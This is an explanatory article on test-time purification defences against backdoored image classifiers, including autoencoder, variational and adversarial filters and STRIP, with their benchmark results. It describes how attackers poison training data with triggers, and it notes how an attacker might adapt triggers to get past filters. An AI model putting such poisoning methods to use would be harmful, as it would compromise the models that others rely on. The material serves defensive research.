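# Test-time purification of backdoored inputs: filters learned on clean data and their cost to accuracy on benign inputs

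## Backdoored models and what a purifier is asked to do

A backdoored model is a machine-learning model that behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output chosen by an attacker whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Test-time purification is a defence that leaves the model unchanged. A purifier alters each input to destroy any trigger in it, and the model then classifies the altered version. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list.

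### How a backdoor gets in

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes two kinds of customer at risk. One sends a network design and training data to an outside firm and gets trained weights back. The other downloads a trained network and adapts it to a new task. In either case, a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training set. The supplier copies some of the images, stamps a trigger on each copy, relabels the copies with a chosen target class, and trains the network more or less as usual. The network learns its intended task from the rest of the data, but also learns from the stamped copies to assign images with the trigger to the target class.

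In one experiment by Gu and colleagues, the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the network classified 90.3% of the stop signs carrying it as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoor still reduced accuracy after they retrained the last layers of a backdoored US-sign network to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 61.6% of images with the trigger.

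The attacker need not be the model's supplier. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed only an insider who can add pictures to the training set and knows nothing about the network or the rest of the data. About 50 poisoned pictures in a face-recognition set of some 600,000 made the attack work more than 90% of the time. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, list attacks that bypass the training data by editing the weights of a released model or flipping single bits in the hardware running it.

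Measuring accuracy on held-out images misses a backdoor because those images don't contain the trigger, which only the attacker has. Gu and colleagues trained 90 backdoored networks on handwritten digits, one for every ordered pair of true digit and target digit. Their error on ordinary digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without a backdoor, and was sometimes lower. Later attacks are just as hard to spot this way. In *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*, Do, Harikumar and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier with patch triggers on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 94.88% of ordinary images correctly, against 94.82% for a clean model, and assigned every triggered image to the target class.

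### Local triggers and triggers that cover the whole image

Many triggers fit a single formula, which Do and colleagues write as

x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here x is the benign image, p is the trigger pattern (an image of the same size), m is a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the image stays as it was. Where m is 1 the pattern replaces it, and anything in between gives a mixture. Take four grey pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white:

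| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign image x | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Pattern p | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x̃ with m = (0, 0, 1, 1), a patch | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| x̃ with m = 0.2 everywhere, a blend | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.32 |

The first pixel of the blend, for instance, is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36.

The two masks pose different problems for a purifier. The patch replaces pixels 3 and 4 and leaves the others unchanged, so a purifier that finds the patch can keep the rest of the image but has to estimate the original values of those two pixels. The blend loses no information, since anyone who knew m and p could solve the equation for x. But the defender knows neither, and every pixel has shifted slightly, so there is no unchanged region to rely on.

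The attack from *BadNets*, which later papers use as the standard patch attack, is local. The patch can be tiny. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) uses 2 × 2 pixels on a 32 × 32 image. The blended attack, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a cartoon of Hello Kitty or a fixed picture of random noise into the entire image. An attacker can blend faintly in the training set, where people may look at the pictures, and more strongly at test time, because a stronger blend succeeds more often. Not all papers use the name this way. The "Blended Attack" baseline in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) is a faint 20 × 20 square in the corner of a much larger image, which makes it a local trigger.

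*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the image slightly instead of adding a pattern. It draws random displacements for a coarse grid of points (4 × 4 in the experiments), scales them down, interpolates them smoothly so that every pixel gets a small displacement, and resamples the image. The same warp is applied to the whole of every image. Networks trained on such images at first learned pixel-level artefacts of the resampling instead of the warp itself. Nguyen and Tran therefore added training images with other random warps and correct labels, so that only the chosen warp would trigger the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, that warp succeeded 99.55% of the time, and the network still classified 93.55% of randomly warped images correctly. Human inspectors misjudged 28.0% of the images in a test of WaNet, and at most 7.7% for any of four older attacks.

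Each of these attacks uses one trigger for every image. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) keeps the mask-and-pattern formula but trains a second network to produce a new trigger for each image, and trains the classifier to ignore triggers made for other images. On CIFAR-10, the matching trigger worked 99.32% of the time. When the trigger was made for a different image, the classifier gave the right label 88.16% of the time. A defender who works out the trigger in one image therefore learns little about the trigger in the next.

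An input-specific trigger can be local or cover the whole image. *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) classifies the input-aware attack as local. The attack by Li and colleagues also uses a different trigger for every image, but it hides a short string of text as invisible noise across the whole image.

### The purifier's two requirements

Write f for the model and P for the purifier. The user receives f(P(x)) in place of f(x), and nothing inside f changes. A purifier has to meet two requirements, which Do and colleagues set out as conditions on a good filter (a filter being a purifier that is itself a trained network, such as an autoencoder):

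- A benign input, one without a trigger, keeps its label after purification.
- A triggered input regains its true label, the one that the same picture would have had without the trigger.

A purifier can easily meet either requirement if it ignores the other. Returning every input unchanged, for example, fully preserves the model's accuracy on benign inputs but leaves every trigger in place. Meeting both is difficult because the same procedure has to handle benign and backdoored inputs, usually without knowing which is which.

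The second requirement goes beyond stopping the attack. A detector that rejects triggered inputs would also stop it, and that may be enough for a face-recognition lock. But a car approaching a stop sign with a sticker on it still has to recognize the sign. Sun and colleagues purify inputs for this reason. They want a correct label for every image in the stream, and a detector would leave some images unlabeled.

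### What the defender has to work with

The defender does not know the trigger or the target class, and often does not know whether the model has a backdoor. Other assumptions vary a good deal from paper to paper, and results are hard to compare without knowing them.

Defenders differ in how much access they have to the model. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) distinguishes white-box defenders, who have the weights and perhaps the training data, from black-box defenders, who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box defenders fall in between and might have, for example, some of the weights or a set of validation images. Black-box access also varies. Sun and colleagues assume access only to the final label, not to the probabilities used to choose it.

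The other variable is the clean set, the data that the defender believes, perhaps wrongly, to be free of triggers and uses to train or calibrate the defence. Do and colleagues assume the clean set is labelled and use 70% of each benchmark's test set for it, which is generous, although they also try much smaller amounts. *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) needs no labels, but it needs images from the same distribution as the model's training data. Sun and colleagues, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, and Yu and colleagues use no task data, but all three groups have to trust large image models that somebody else trained. Yu and colleagues state that they assume their image-tagging model is free of the backdoor.

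A defender who has the weights can use model repair instead of purification, changing the weights until the backdoor is gone. Two kinds of user cannot easily do this and are left with control over only the input. Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, and *Lite-BD* (2026) addresses their case. Others have the weights but lack the computing power to retrain. Chen and colleagues have in mind a developer of this second kind, who has bought a model from a third party and wants a safeguard that needs little computation and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

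A purifier works with a finished model and handles one test input at a time. Cleaning a training set instead removes poisoned examples before training, so it requires control of the training data. Removing backdoor triggers also differs from removing adversarial perturbations, because a trigger works only if someone has trained the model to respond to it, while adversarial perturbations exploit accidental weaknesses in an honestly trained model.

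### Three metrics, and why two are not enough

Researchers score purifiers with three percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of benign inputs that the model classifies correctly after purification. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that it still assigns to the attacker's target class. Recovery accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that receive their true label. Some papers use other names. Do and colleagues call the attack success rate "Trojan accuracy", and Yu and colleagues call recovery accuracy "poison accuracy". *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark that pairs 12 attacks with 16 defences, calls recovery accuracy R-Acc.

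A purifier can lower the attack success rate without restoring most of the correct labels. Suppose ten triggered photographs arrive, none of them of an aeroplane, and "aeroplane" is the target class. With no purifier, the model labels all ten "aeroplane", so the attack success rate is 100% and recovery accuracy is 0%. Now suppose a crude purifier heavily blurs the photographs before the model classifies them. The model still labels one "aeroplane", but it labels three correctly. The other six are too blurred to classify properly, so it labels a dog "cat", for example, and a lorry "ship". The attack success rate has dropped to 10%, but seven of the ten labels are wrong, so recovery accuracy is only 30%.

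Published results contain cases like this. Yu and colleagues tested ShrinkPad, which shrinks an image and pads the border, against the blended attack on CIFAR-10. It reduced the attack success rate to 0.56%, but recovery accuracy was only 36.85%, so more than six in ten triggered images received a label that was neither the true one nor the attacker's. Clean accuracy also fell, from 87.96% to 59.14%, which would have given a reader some warning. A more troubling case is DataElixir, a purifier built on an image-generating diffusion model, which they tested against the same attack on GTSRB, a benchmark of German traffic signs. It recovered the true label for just 31.24% of triggered images, even though its clean accuracy of 94.26% and attack success rate of 2.28% look excellent. Yu and colleagues ran both methods as rivals to their own, under conditions they chose, so the exact numbers deserve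 some caution. Even so, high clean accuracy and low attack success don't establish that a purifier recovers the true labels, and some papers don't report recovery in their main comparison tables, including that of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy.

How much the wrong labels matter depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker impersonating a particular employee gains nothing if the lock identifies them as some third person. But Gu and colleagues also consider untargeted attacks, which succeed whenever the model gets a triggered input wrong. By that standard, the attack succeeds on seven out of ten of the blurred photographs above.

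The attack success rate also depends on whether images of the target class are counted. If the target is "aeroplane", a triggered picture of an aeroplane should still be classified as "aeroplane", and counting it as a successful attack would leave even a perfect purifier with a rate of about 10% on a ten-class benchmark. Do and colleagues therefore exclude images of the target class when they compute attack success for single-target attacks. Including these images can also inflate recovery accuracy. With no defence, Yu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 100% and a recovery accuracy of exactly 10% for three of their attacks on CIFAR-10. A model that labels everything "aeroplane" would get the same scores if a tenth of the pictures were of aeroplanes.

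## Filtering every input with a network trained on clean data

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor trigger without finding it. One way is to train a network to reconstruct images, using only benign ones, then pass every input through it and give the model the reconstructed copy. If an image contains a trigger, the network should reconstruct the dog or traffic sign well but the trigger badly, because it has only learned to reconstruct what benign images contain.

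If this works, the defender can ignore almost everything about the attack: the trigger's shape and position, the target class, the number of triggers, and even whether the model has a backdoor. There is also no detector to calibrate or fool. Filtering is most appealing where triggers are hardest to find, because it doesn't require finding them. Do and colleagues tried to reconstruct the triggers of the input-aware attack, which makes a new one for each image, using an established search method, Neural Cleanse, and three methods of their own. None of the four recovered the original triggers.

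### An autoencoder for handwritten digits

Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, built the simplest version. Their filter is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image into a short list of numbers (the code) and then expands the code back into an image. Training minimises the average squared difference between input and output:

E = (1/2n) Σ ‖F(xᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

Here F is the filter and x₁ to xₙ are the benign training images. The formula includes neither labels nor the model, so the defender can treat the model as a black box.

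The filter, an autoencoder, was tested on MNIST, a benchmark of small images of handwritten digits, with one clean classifier and ten backdoored ones, one for each target digit. The triggers were pictures of the digit 4 printed in computer fonts, and without a defence they produced the attacker's label 99.2% of the time. The autoencoder was trained only on the 60,000 handwritten training digits. With it in place, 9.8% of the printed 4s still produced the attacker's label. The backdoored networks' average accuracy on handwritten digits fell by 2.36 percentage points, to 95.41%, while the clean network's fell by 1.00 point.

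The 9.8% is close to the 10% that a network with no backdoor would score on the same test. Liu and colleagues averaged the result over ten networks whose target labels ran from 0 to 9, and whatever label a classifier gives to a printed 4 is the target in exactly one of those ten cases. The filter therefore seems to have disabled the backdoor almost completely. This is supported by the backdoored networks' answers on filtered printed 4s, which matched the clean network's 96.8% of the time.

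But these triggers were unusually easy to spoil. Each was a whole image from a different distribution, so the filter could distort all of it without harming anything a legitimate user would send. A patch on a photograph is harder to spoil. A 5 × 5 patch covers about 2.4% of a 32 × 32 image, and the filter has to ruin the patch while keeping the rest clear enough to classify. A filter for photographs must also be able to reproduce edges, corners and blocks of colour anywhere in the frame, so it can reproduce a patch made of them. Even a poor copy can activate the backdoor, because the attacker has trained the model to respond to the patch.

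Training on clean data does not by itself make a network remove triggers. A network that copied its input exactly would have zero reconstruction error on benign images, but it would copy triggers exactly too. The narrow code in the middle of the network prevents this because it cannot hold everything in the input. A filter's designer therefore has to restrict what passes through in a way that removes triggers more than the content the model needs.

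### Rebuilding from a dictionary of benign patterns

One way to restrict a filter is to give it a fixed stock of parts. Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues (2020), in *CLEANN*, learn a dictionary of patterns from benign data and approximate each new piece of data as a weighted sum of a few of them. The dictionary D and the weights V are the ones that minimise

‖X − DV‖² + γ‖V‖₀

where the columns of X are benign examples, ‖V‖₀ counts the weights that are not zero, and γ sets the price of using another pattern. Benign data comes out nearly intact. Anything unlike the benign examples comes out with a large error, because no small combination of the stored patterns matches it.

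CLEANN applies the idea twice, once to the input and once to features inside the model. It first cuts the picture into small squares (4 × 4 pixels for digits and traffic signs, 8 × 8 for faces) and converts each into spatial frequencies, which separate smooth shading from fine detail. It then approximates each square with five patterns from a dictionary of 1,000, blanks out the regions where the error is abnormally high, and leaves the rest of the picture unaltered. The only rebuilding happens at the model's next-to-last layer, where CLEANN replaces the computed features with a sparse approximation from a second dictionary. CLEANN therefore needs access to the model's internals.

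The method needs very little data, however. For GTSRB, a traffic-sign benchmark, Javaheripi and colleagues used 430 unlabelled images and about 11 seconds of preparation on a GPU. When the trigger was a small white square, the attack success rate fell from 99.4% to 0%, clean accuracy did not change, and 94.7% of the triggered signs regained their true label. With a Firefox logo as the trigger, 83.5% did. On a face-recognition model with 74.9% clean accuracy, attack success was 0% for both triggers tested, but the true label was recovered for 70.1% of faces with a square and only 41.38% of faces with a watermark spread over much of the face.

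The attack success rates of zero partly reflect detection, because CLEANN discards any input that either stage flags, and the formula for attack success counts every flagged trigger as defeated. The recovery figures are a better guide to purification. The method also depends on triggers having stronger high frequencies than natural pictures, as the watermark did. Javaheripi and colleagues tested only fixed squares, a logo and a watermark. A smooth warp or a faint blend of another photograph would leave much less for the input stage to detect.

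### Adding the model's answer to the loss

Do and colleagues retested the 2017 autoencoder, under the name Input Processing, against a harder set of attacks:

- **Patches:** twenty 5 × 5 patches of random pixels, each with its own randomly chosen position.
- **Noise blend:** full-size pictures of random noise, mixed in at 10%.
- **Image blend:** five real pictures with colourful, repetitive patterns, such as sweets or crayons, also mixed in at 10%.
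- **Input-aware:** a different trigger for each image.
- **WaNet:** a slight, smooth warp of the whole image.

On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, the plain autoencoder cut attack success to 2.74% for patches and 0.78% for noise blends. Attack success stayed much higher for input-aware triggers (20.48%), WaNet (34.85%) and image blends (35.85%). The small patches were probably easy to remove because they were random pixels, which an autoencoder blurs. Triggers closer to ordinary picture content survived more often.

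Their own basic method, input filtering (IF), adds a term to the loss. Writing x° for the filtered image F(x) and y for the true label,

L_IF = −log p(y | x°) + λ₁‖x° − x‖

The reconstruction term, ‖x° − x‖, weighted by λ₁, keeps the filtered image close to the original. The label term, −log p(y | x°), depends on the probability p that the model gives to the true label after filtering. It is 0 when p is 1 and rises to about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training changes only the filter, but the label term requires labelled images. The defender also has to calculate how changes to the filtered image affect the model's output, which normally requires the model's weights. IF is therefore not a black-box method, unlike the 2017 method.

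The label term made a large difference against WaNet. On CIFAR-10, attack success was 34.85% with the plain autoencoder and 4.82% with IF; on GTSRB, it was 62.33% and 9.83%. This is surprising because neither filter was trained on warped images, but the clean accuracies suggest a possible explanation. The plain autoencoder lowered clean accuracy by 10.73 points on the GTSRB model with the WaNet backdoor, but by less than half a point on the models with other backdoors. Its slight blurring may have resembled the resampling in a warp and so triggered the backdoor on benign signs. If so, the label term penalises this error, because a benign sign that the model assigns to the target class has a low probability for its true label. Do and colleagues give the more general reason that the term keeps the filter's output from harming the model even when that output looks very similar to the input.

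The label term helped much less against image blends. On CIFAR-10, attack success was 37.48% with IF, slightly above the plain autoencoder's 35.85%, and on GTSRB it was between 52% and 53% with both filters. The term was more useful on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, where attack success was 73.63% with the plain autoencoder and 59.39% with IF.

### Limiting the information that passes

Variational input filtering (VIF) puts a price on information. Its filter is a variational autoencoder, whose encoder does not output a fixed code. For each number in the code it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random draw z from that bell curve. The loss is

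L_VIF = L_IF + λ₂ D_KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the distribution of codes that the encoder gives for image x, and p(z) is a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that is the same for every image. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far the two are apart. For a single number in the code it equals

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If the encoder gives μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the penalty is 0, but the decoder receives only noise, with no information about the image. To convey any information, the encoder has to shift the mean or narrow the spread, and both raise the penalty. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.8, the penalty is 0.17. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, which specifies the number much more precisely, it is 3.81. A detail is worth encoding only if it lowers the label and reconstruction terms by more than it adds to the penalty, which trigger details never do on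 benign training images.

The link to information is exact. Averaged over images x,

average of D_KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = D_KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) + I(x, z)

where q(z) is the distribution of codes over all the images together and I(x, z) is the mutual information, the amount that the code reveals about the image. Neither quantity on the right can be negative, so the average penalty is a ceiling on the mutual information. And since the decoder sees only z, the filtered image cannot carry more information about x than z does.

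This ceiling offers limited protection. It applies to an average over benign images, so the code for a triggered image, which is unlike the encoder's training images, may carry more information. The ceiling also limits how much information survives, but not which information.

Finally, it applies only to information that passes through the code. Do and colleagues showed this by training a VIF filter with skip connections, which are direct links from early layers to late ones that bypass the code. This filter lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 0.27 points, but attack success stayed between 98.85% and 100% for all five attacks. Its KL penalty was almost zero because the image bypassed the code. The filter was trained only on clean data, yet it reproduced triggers that were absent from that data. The simplest of the four designs they compared blocked most triggers but lowered clean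 accuracy by 33 to 41 points. A design of intermediate complexity recovered the most true labels, and they used it for their main experiments on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with λ₂ = 0.003.

### Training against synthetic triggers

VIF makes no use of what the backdoored model could reveal about its own weaknesses. Adversarial input filtering (AIF) does. It drops the KL term, returns to a plain autoencoder, and trains it alongside a second network, a generator that invents triggers. A round of training goes as follows:

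1. Take a benign image x with true label y, and pick a class k at random.
2. The generator turns random noise and the class k into a mask m and a pattern p. The usual blending formula combines them with x to give a synthetic triggered image x̃.
3. Update the generator to lower −log p(k | x̃) + λ₀ max(‖m‖ − δ, 0) − λ₃ log p(k | F(x̃)).
4. Update the filter to lower L_IF − λ₄ log p(y | F(x̃)) + λ₅‖F(x̃) − x‖.

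The generator's loss is low when the model assigns the synthetic image to class k, when the mask is small (δ is the permitted size), and when the model still chooses k after filtering. So the generator produces the triggers that the current filter handles worst. The filter's loss adds two terms for the synthetic image to L_IF. The first penalizes the filter when the model doesn't give the filtered image its true label. The second compares the filtered image with the original x rather than with x̃, so the filter learns to remove the trigger instead of copying it.

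As the filter improves, the generator can defeat it by making its triggers bigger, despite the penalty on large masks. Very large triggers leave the filter too little of the image to work with, and also make it worse at redrawing benign images. Do and colleagues therefore scale down any mask larger than δ. Without this cap, the filter reduced clean accuracy more in all ten comparisons on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but it stopped some attacks better. For image blends on GTSRB, attack success was 0.92% without the cap and 7.47% with it.

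AIF still needs only clean data from the defender, but it no longer relies on the argument that a filter cannot reproduce patterns absent from its training data. Its filter is trained on thousands of triggers other than the attacker's, and the defense depends on learning to remove these carrying over to the attacker's trigger.

### Results by attack

For CIFAR-10, Do and colleagues trained the filters on 7,000 labelled images and tested them on 3,000. For GTSRB, they used 8,826 and 3,804. Before filtering, every attack succeeded more than 99% of the time. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate after filtering, then the recovery accuracy, both in per cent. Do and colleagues report recovery accuracy as a drop from the model's original clean accuracy, so the table's figures are the original accuracy minus that drop.

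| Benchmark | Attack | IF | VIF | AIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patches | 2.30 / 87.0 | 2.52 / 83.6 | 2.37 / 85.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise blend | 1.01 / 90.1 | 1.22 / 87.5 | 1.14 / 88.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Image blend | 37.48 / 60.8 | 10.52 / 78.6 | 1.96 / 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Input-aware | 16.35 / 75.6 | 3.07 / 82.2 | 5.30 / 82.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 4.82 / 87.5 | 3.96 / 83.6 | 1.22 / 88.6 |
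| GTSRB | Patches | 0.00 / 96.9 | 0.00 / 95.9 | 0.00 / 97.6 |
| GTSRB | Noise blend | 0.03 / 97.9 | 0.00 / 98.3 | 0.00 / 98.6 |
| GTSRB | Image blend | 52.27 / 47.4 | 12.12 / 82.8 | 7.47 / 89.8 |
| GTSRB | Input-aware | 0.66 / 95.4 | 0.03 / 97.1 | 0.05 / 97.6 |
| GTSRB | WaNet | 9.83 / 89.5 | 3.67 / 95.3 | 0.50 / 98.7 |

The three filters stop patch and noise-blend attacks about equally well, and on CIFAR-10 the simplest one, IF, recovers the correct label most often. The KL term and the synthetic triggers make a clear difference against image blends, where attack success on CIFAR-10 drops from 37.48% with IF to 10.52% with VIF and 1.96% with AIF. VIF does slightly better than AIF against input-aware triggers on both benchmarks.

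On the backdoored CIFAR-10 models, filtering lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 3.2 to 4.8 percentage points with IF, 4.3 to 5.6 with AIF, and 6.4 to 8.0 with VIF. On GTSRB, no filter lowered it by more than 0.6 points. Do and colleagues attribute AIF's advantage over VIF to its removing mainly the detail it was trained to treat as dangerous, whereas VIF removes fine detail of every kind. On CelebA, however, AIF was less effective than VIF against image blends, leaving attack success at 18.40% compared with 14.32%. Those figures include some ordinary mistakes, because the model was only about 79% accurate on benign faces.

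The filtered images in Do and colleagues' study showed that the filters mostly blurred patches and input-aware triggers instead of removing them. Blurring was enough to deactivate the triggers in models whose attackers had not planned for a filter. An attacker who expected one could add blurred copies of the trigger to the poisoned training data, so that the model would respond to those too. The five attacks in the table do not test this.

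In an all-target attack, the trigger shifts every image to the next class, so that a 3 is classified as a 4. VIF and AIF handled these attacks about as well as single-target ones on the photographs in CIFAR-10, but not on the simpler images in MNIST, the easiest of the benchmarks. On MNIST, attack success after filtering was 49.67% for VIF and 19.31% for AIF against patches, and 63.58% and 23.90% against input-aware triggers. In the single-target versions of the same attacks, it was at most 4% with either filter. Do and colleagues, who report these results, note that AIF is clearly better than VIF here but do not explain the failures.

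### Why large triggers prevent recovery

On CIFAR-10, Do and colleagues also tested larger patches and stronger noise blends. The last column of the table below shows how far recovery accuracy with VIF fell below the model's original clean accuracy.

| Trigger | Attack success, IF (%) | Attack success, VIF (%) | Attack success, AIF (%) | Recovery shortfall, VIF (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 patch (2% of the image) | 2.30 | 2.52 | 2.37 | 11.27 |
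| 11 × 11 patch (12%) | 6.33 | 3.89 | 3.33 | 31.07 |
| 17 × 17 patch (28%) | 22.52 | 5.41 | 7.56 | 55.60 |
| 23 × 23 patch (52%) | 64.41 | 7.22 | 28.07 | 77.73 |
| Noise blend at 10% | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.14 | 7.10 |
| Noise blend at 30% | 1.26 | 1.44 | 1.33 | 27.57 |
| Noise blend at 50% | 27.59 | 0.74 | 7.00 | 67.33 |
| Noise blend at 70% | 49.37 | 0.22 | 31.41 | 80.80 |

VIF continues to block the attack as triggers grow, but fewer of the true labels are recovered. With a 70% noise blend, the attack success rate is only 0.22%. Assuming clean accuracy started near 95%, as it did in the standard attack, recovery accuracy is about 14%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

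With patches, some of this loss is unavoidable. If a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 7 are identical except for the bar at the top of the 7, a patch that covers the bar turns them into the same image. A deterministic filter must return the same output for both, so the model will mislabel at least one of them, no matter how much training data or computing power is available. The filter can use the visible part of an image to estimate what the patch hides, but the estimate gets worse as the patch grows.

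The filter fails on strong blends for a different reason. When the trigger has a weight of 0.7, the original picture is still present but keeps only 30% of its contrast, and the filter's benign training images include nothing that faint under that much noise. IF, which lacks the KL term, had an even larger shortfall of 83.10 points, so the KL term is not the cause.

AIF is less effective against large triggers, which is consistent with its training against synthetic triggers of limited size. But removing the cap on mask size slightly raised attack success for both the largest patch, to 29.96%, and the strongest blend, to 38.74%.

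Triggers this large are easy to see, so they are less useful to an attacker when someone inspects the inputs. When nobody does, an attacker who only wants to cause errors can still use a trigger that VIF has deactivated. Do and colleagues call the poor recovery inevitable for filters such as VIF and AIF. To avoid wrong answers in these cases, they suggest a variant that rejects an input if filtering changes its label.

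### Learned filters since 2025

More recent work tends to drop part of the original method. REFINE (2025) still trains a network on clean images to transform every input, but it also changes how the model's output labels are interpreted. Yu and colleagues object that a defender in a strict black-box setting has no clean data from the task, and that transforming an input can alter its detail and meaning. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy alter only the regions of an input they first show to influence the model's prediction.

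*SpeechGuard* (2026), a defence for speech-recognition models, also uses an autoencoder but trains it on triggered recordings rather than clean ones. A detector first picks out triggered recordings, and the defender takes 100 of them at random. From these, the autoencoder learns to produce a mask over time and frequency that separates speech from trigger. The target masks come from comparing each triggered recording with a clean one, usually of the same word or class. In *SpeechGuard*'s experiments, this lowered attack success by more than 90% in every case. It worked best for triggers such as ultrasound and environmental noise, whose energy is concentrated in few places, so the mask could remove them and leave most of the speech. With random noise as the trigger, accuracy on the purified recordings fell to around 60%.

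The autoencoder learns what to remove by training on real triggers, which it cannot learn from clean data alone. But the defender must first find 100 triggered recordings, and filtering was originally attractive because it required none.

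## Purifying only what looks suspicious

A filter that runs on every input can lower accuracy even for users who never encounter an attack. If most inputs are benign, a defender may do better with selective purification, which alters only the inputs, or parts of inputs, that fail some test.

A benign input that passes the test reaches the model unaltered, so its predicted label does not change. Purification therefore cannot lower clean accuracy by more than the test's false positive rate, the share of benign inputs that it flags. With a false positive rate of 1%, even a very crude purifier lowers clean accuracy by at most one percentage point. But a triggered input that passes the test also reaches the model unaltered, so the attack success rate cannot fall much below the miss rate, the share of triggered inputs that the test fails to flag. An attacker who knows the test can look for triggers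 that it misses.

### Comparing labels before and after filtering

Do and colleagues use their filters in a test they call filtering then contrasting. The model classifies each image before and after filtering. If the two labels agree, the defence returns that label; otherwise, it treats the image as triggered and discards it. Disabling a trigger should move the label away from the target class, while filtering a benign image should leave its label unchanged.

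The comparison makes a difference only if the defence discards images whose label changes after filtering. If it returned the filtered label instead, the results would be the same as with plain filtering, because the two labels agree on every other image. Contrasting therefore turns wrong labels into refusals, but it never recovers the true label of an image that it flags.

Each table cell gives the false positive rate and then the miss rate, in per cent, for the versions built on the variational filter (VIF) and the adversarially trained filter (AIF).

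| Attack | CIFAR-10, VIF | CIFAR-10, AIF | CelebA, VIF | CelebA, AIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 11.00 / 2.63 | 8.87 / 1.96 | 18.90 / 9.09 | 20.95 / 7.71 |
| Noise blend | 10.67 / 1.26 | 8.73 / 0.89 | 18.50 / 11.67 | 19.08 / 12.82 |
| Image blend | 11.03 / 10.89 | 8.77 / 2.15 | 18.09 / 14.30 | 19.29 / 18.65 |
| Input-aware | 10.63 / 3.67 | 8.27 / 5.93 | 16.37 / 11.54 | 16.54 / 10.43 |
| WaNet | 11.40 / 4.26 | 7.93 / 1.56 | 17.22 / 8.34 | 16.55 / 12.87 |

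On the CelebA model with the patch backdoor, VIF lowered clean accuracy by only 4.63 points but changed the label of 18.90% of benign images. The two figures differ because some changes correct a mistake or replace one wrong label with another. Refusing to label every image whose label changes would reject almost a fifth of benign faces, but this is less harmful than it sounds. For both figures to hold, images the model had already misclassified must account for at least 7 of those 18.9 points, and refusing to label them does no harm.

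The labels the user receives are also more reliable. On the CIFAR-10 model with the patch backdoor, the VIF version rejects 11% of benign images, but the figures imply that roughly 96 to 98% of its labels for the rest are correct. Plain VIF labels every image and is correct about 87% of the time.

Do and colleagues recommend contrasting mainly for large triggers, where recovery won't work anyway. Against a 70% noise blend, the VIF version missed 0.26% of triggered images but refused 11.57% of benign ones.

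### Blending each input with clean images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks inputs for triggers without using a filter. An ordinary trigger works on any image, so it should still work when another image is laid over it. In one example, the attacker's target is the digit 7 and the trigger is a small square in the corner. A handwritten 8 is blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. The model's answers vary with the overlaid digit when the square is absent, but are always 7 when it is present.

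STRIP makes N such blends of each input and averages the entropy of the model's predictions:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Here yₙᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i for blend n. A prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 1, and a completely certain one has an entropy of 0. STRIP flags inputs whose average entropy is low.

This formula measures how uncertain the model's prediction is for each blend. It doesn't measure whether the prediction changes between blends, so a model that predicted a different digit with full confidence each time would also score 0. But overlaying two pictures usually makes the prediction uncertain, and Gao and colleagues measured a wide gap between benign and triggered images. For one small trigger on CIFAR-10, the lowest average among 2,000 benign images was 0.029, while the highest among 2,000 triggered images was below 0.00000001.

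The defender can set the threshold without seeing a trigger. Gao and colleagues measure the entropy of held-out clean images, fit a normal distribution, and pick the threshold that would flag a chosen share of them. On MNIST with the square trigger, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074, so a false positive rate of 1% put the threshold at 0.026. At that setting, STRIP missed 1.85% of triggered digits. It missed none in their main tests on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Ten blends per image were enough for GTSRB and added about 6 milliseconds to the 4.6 needed to classify the image.

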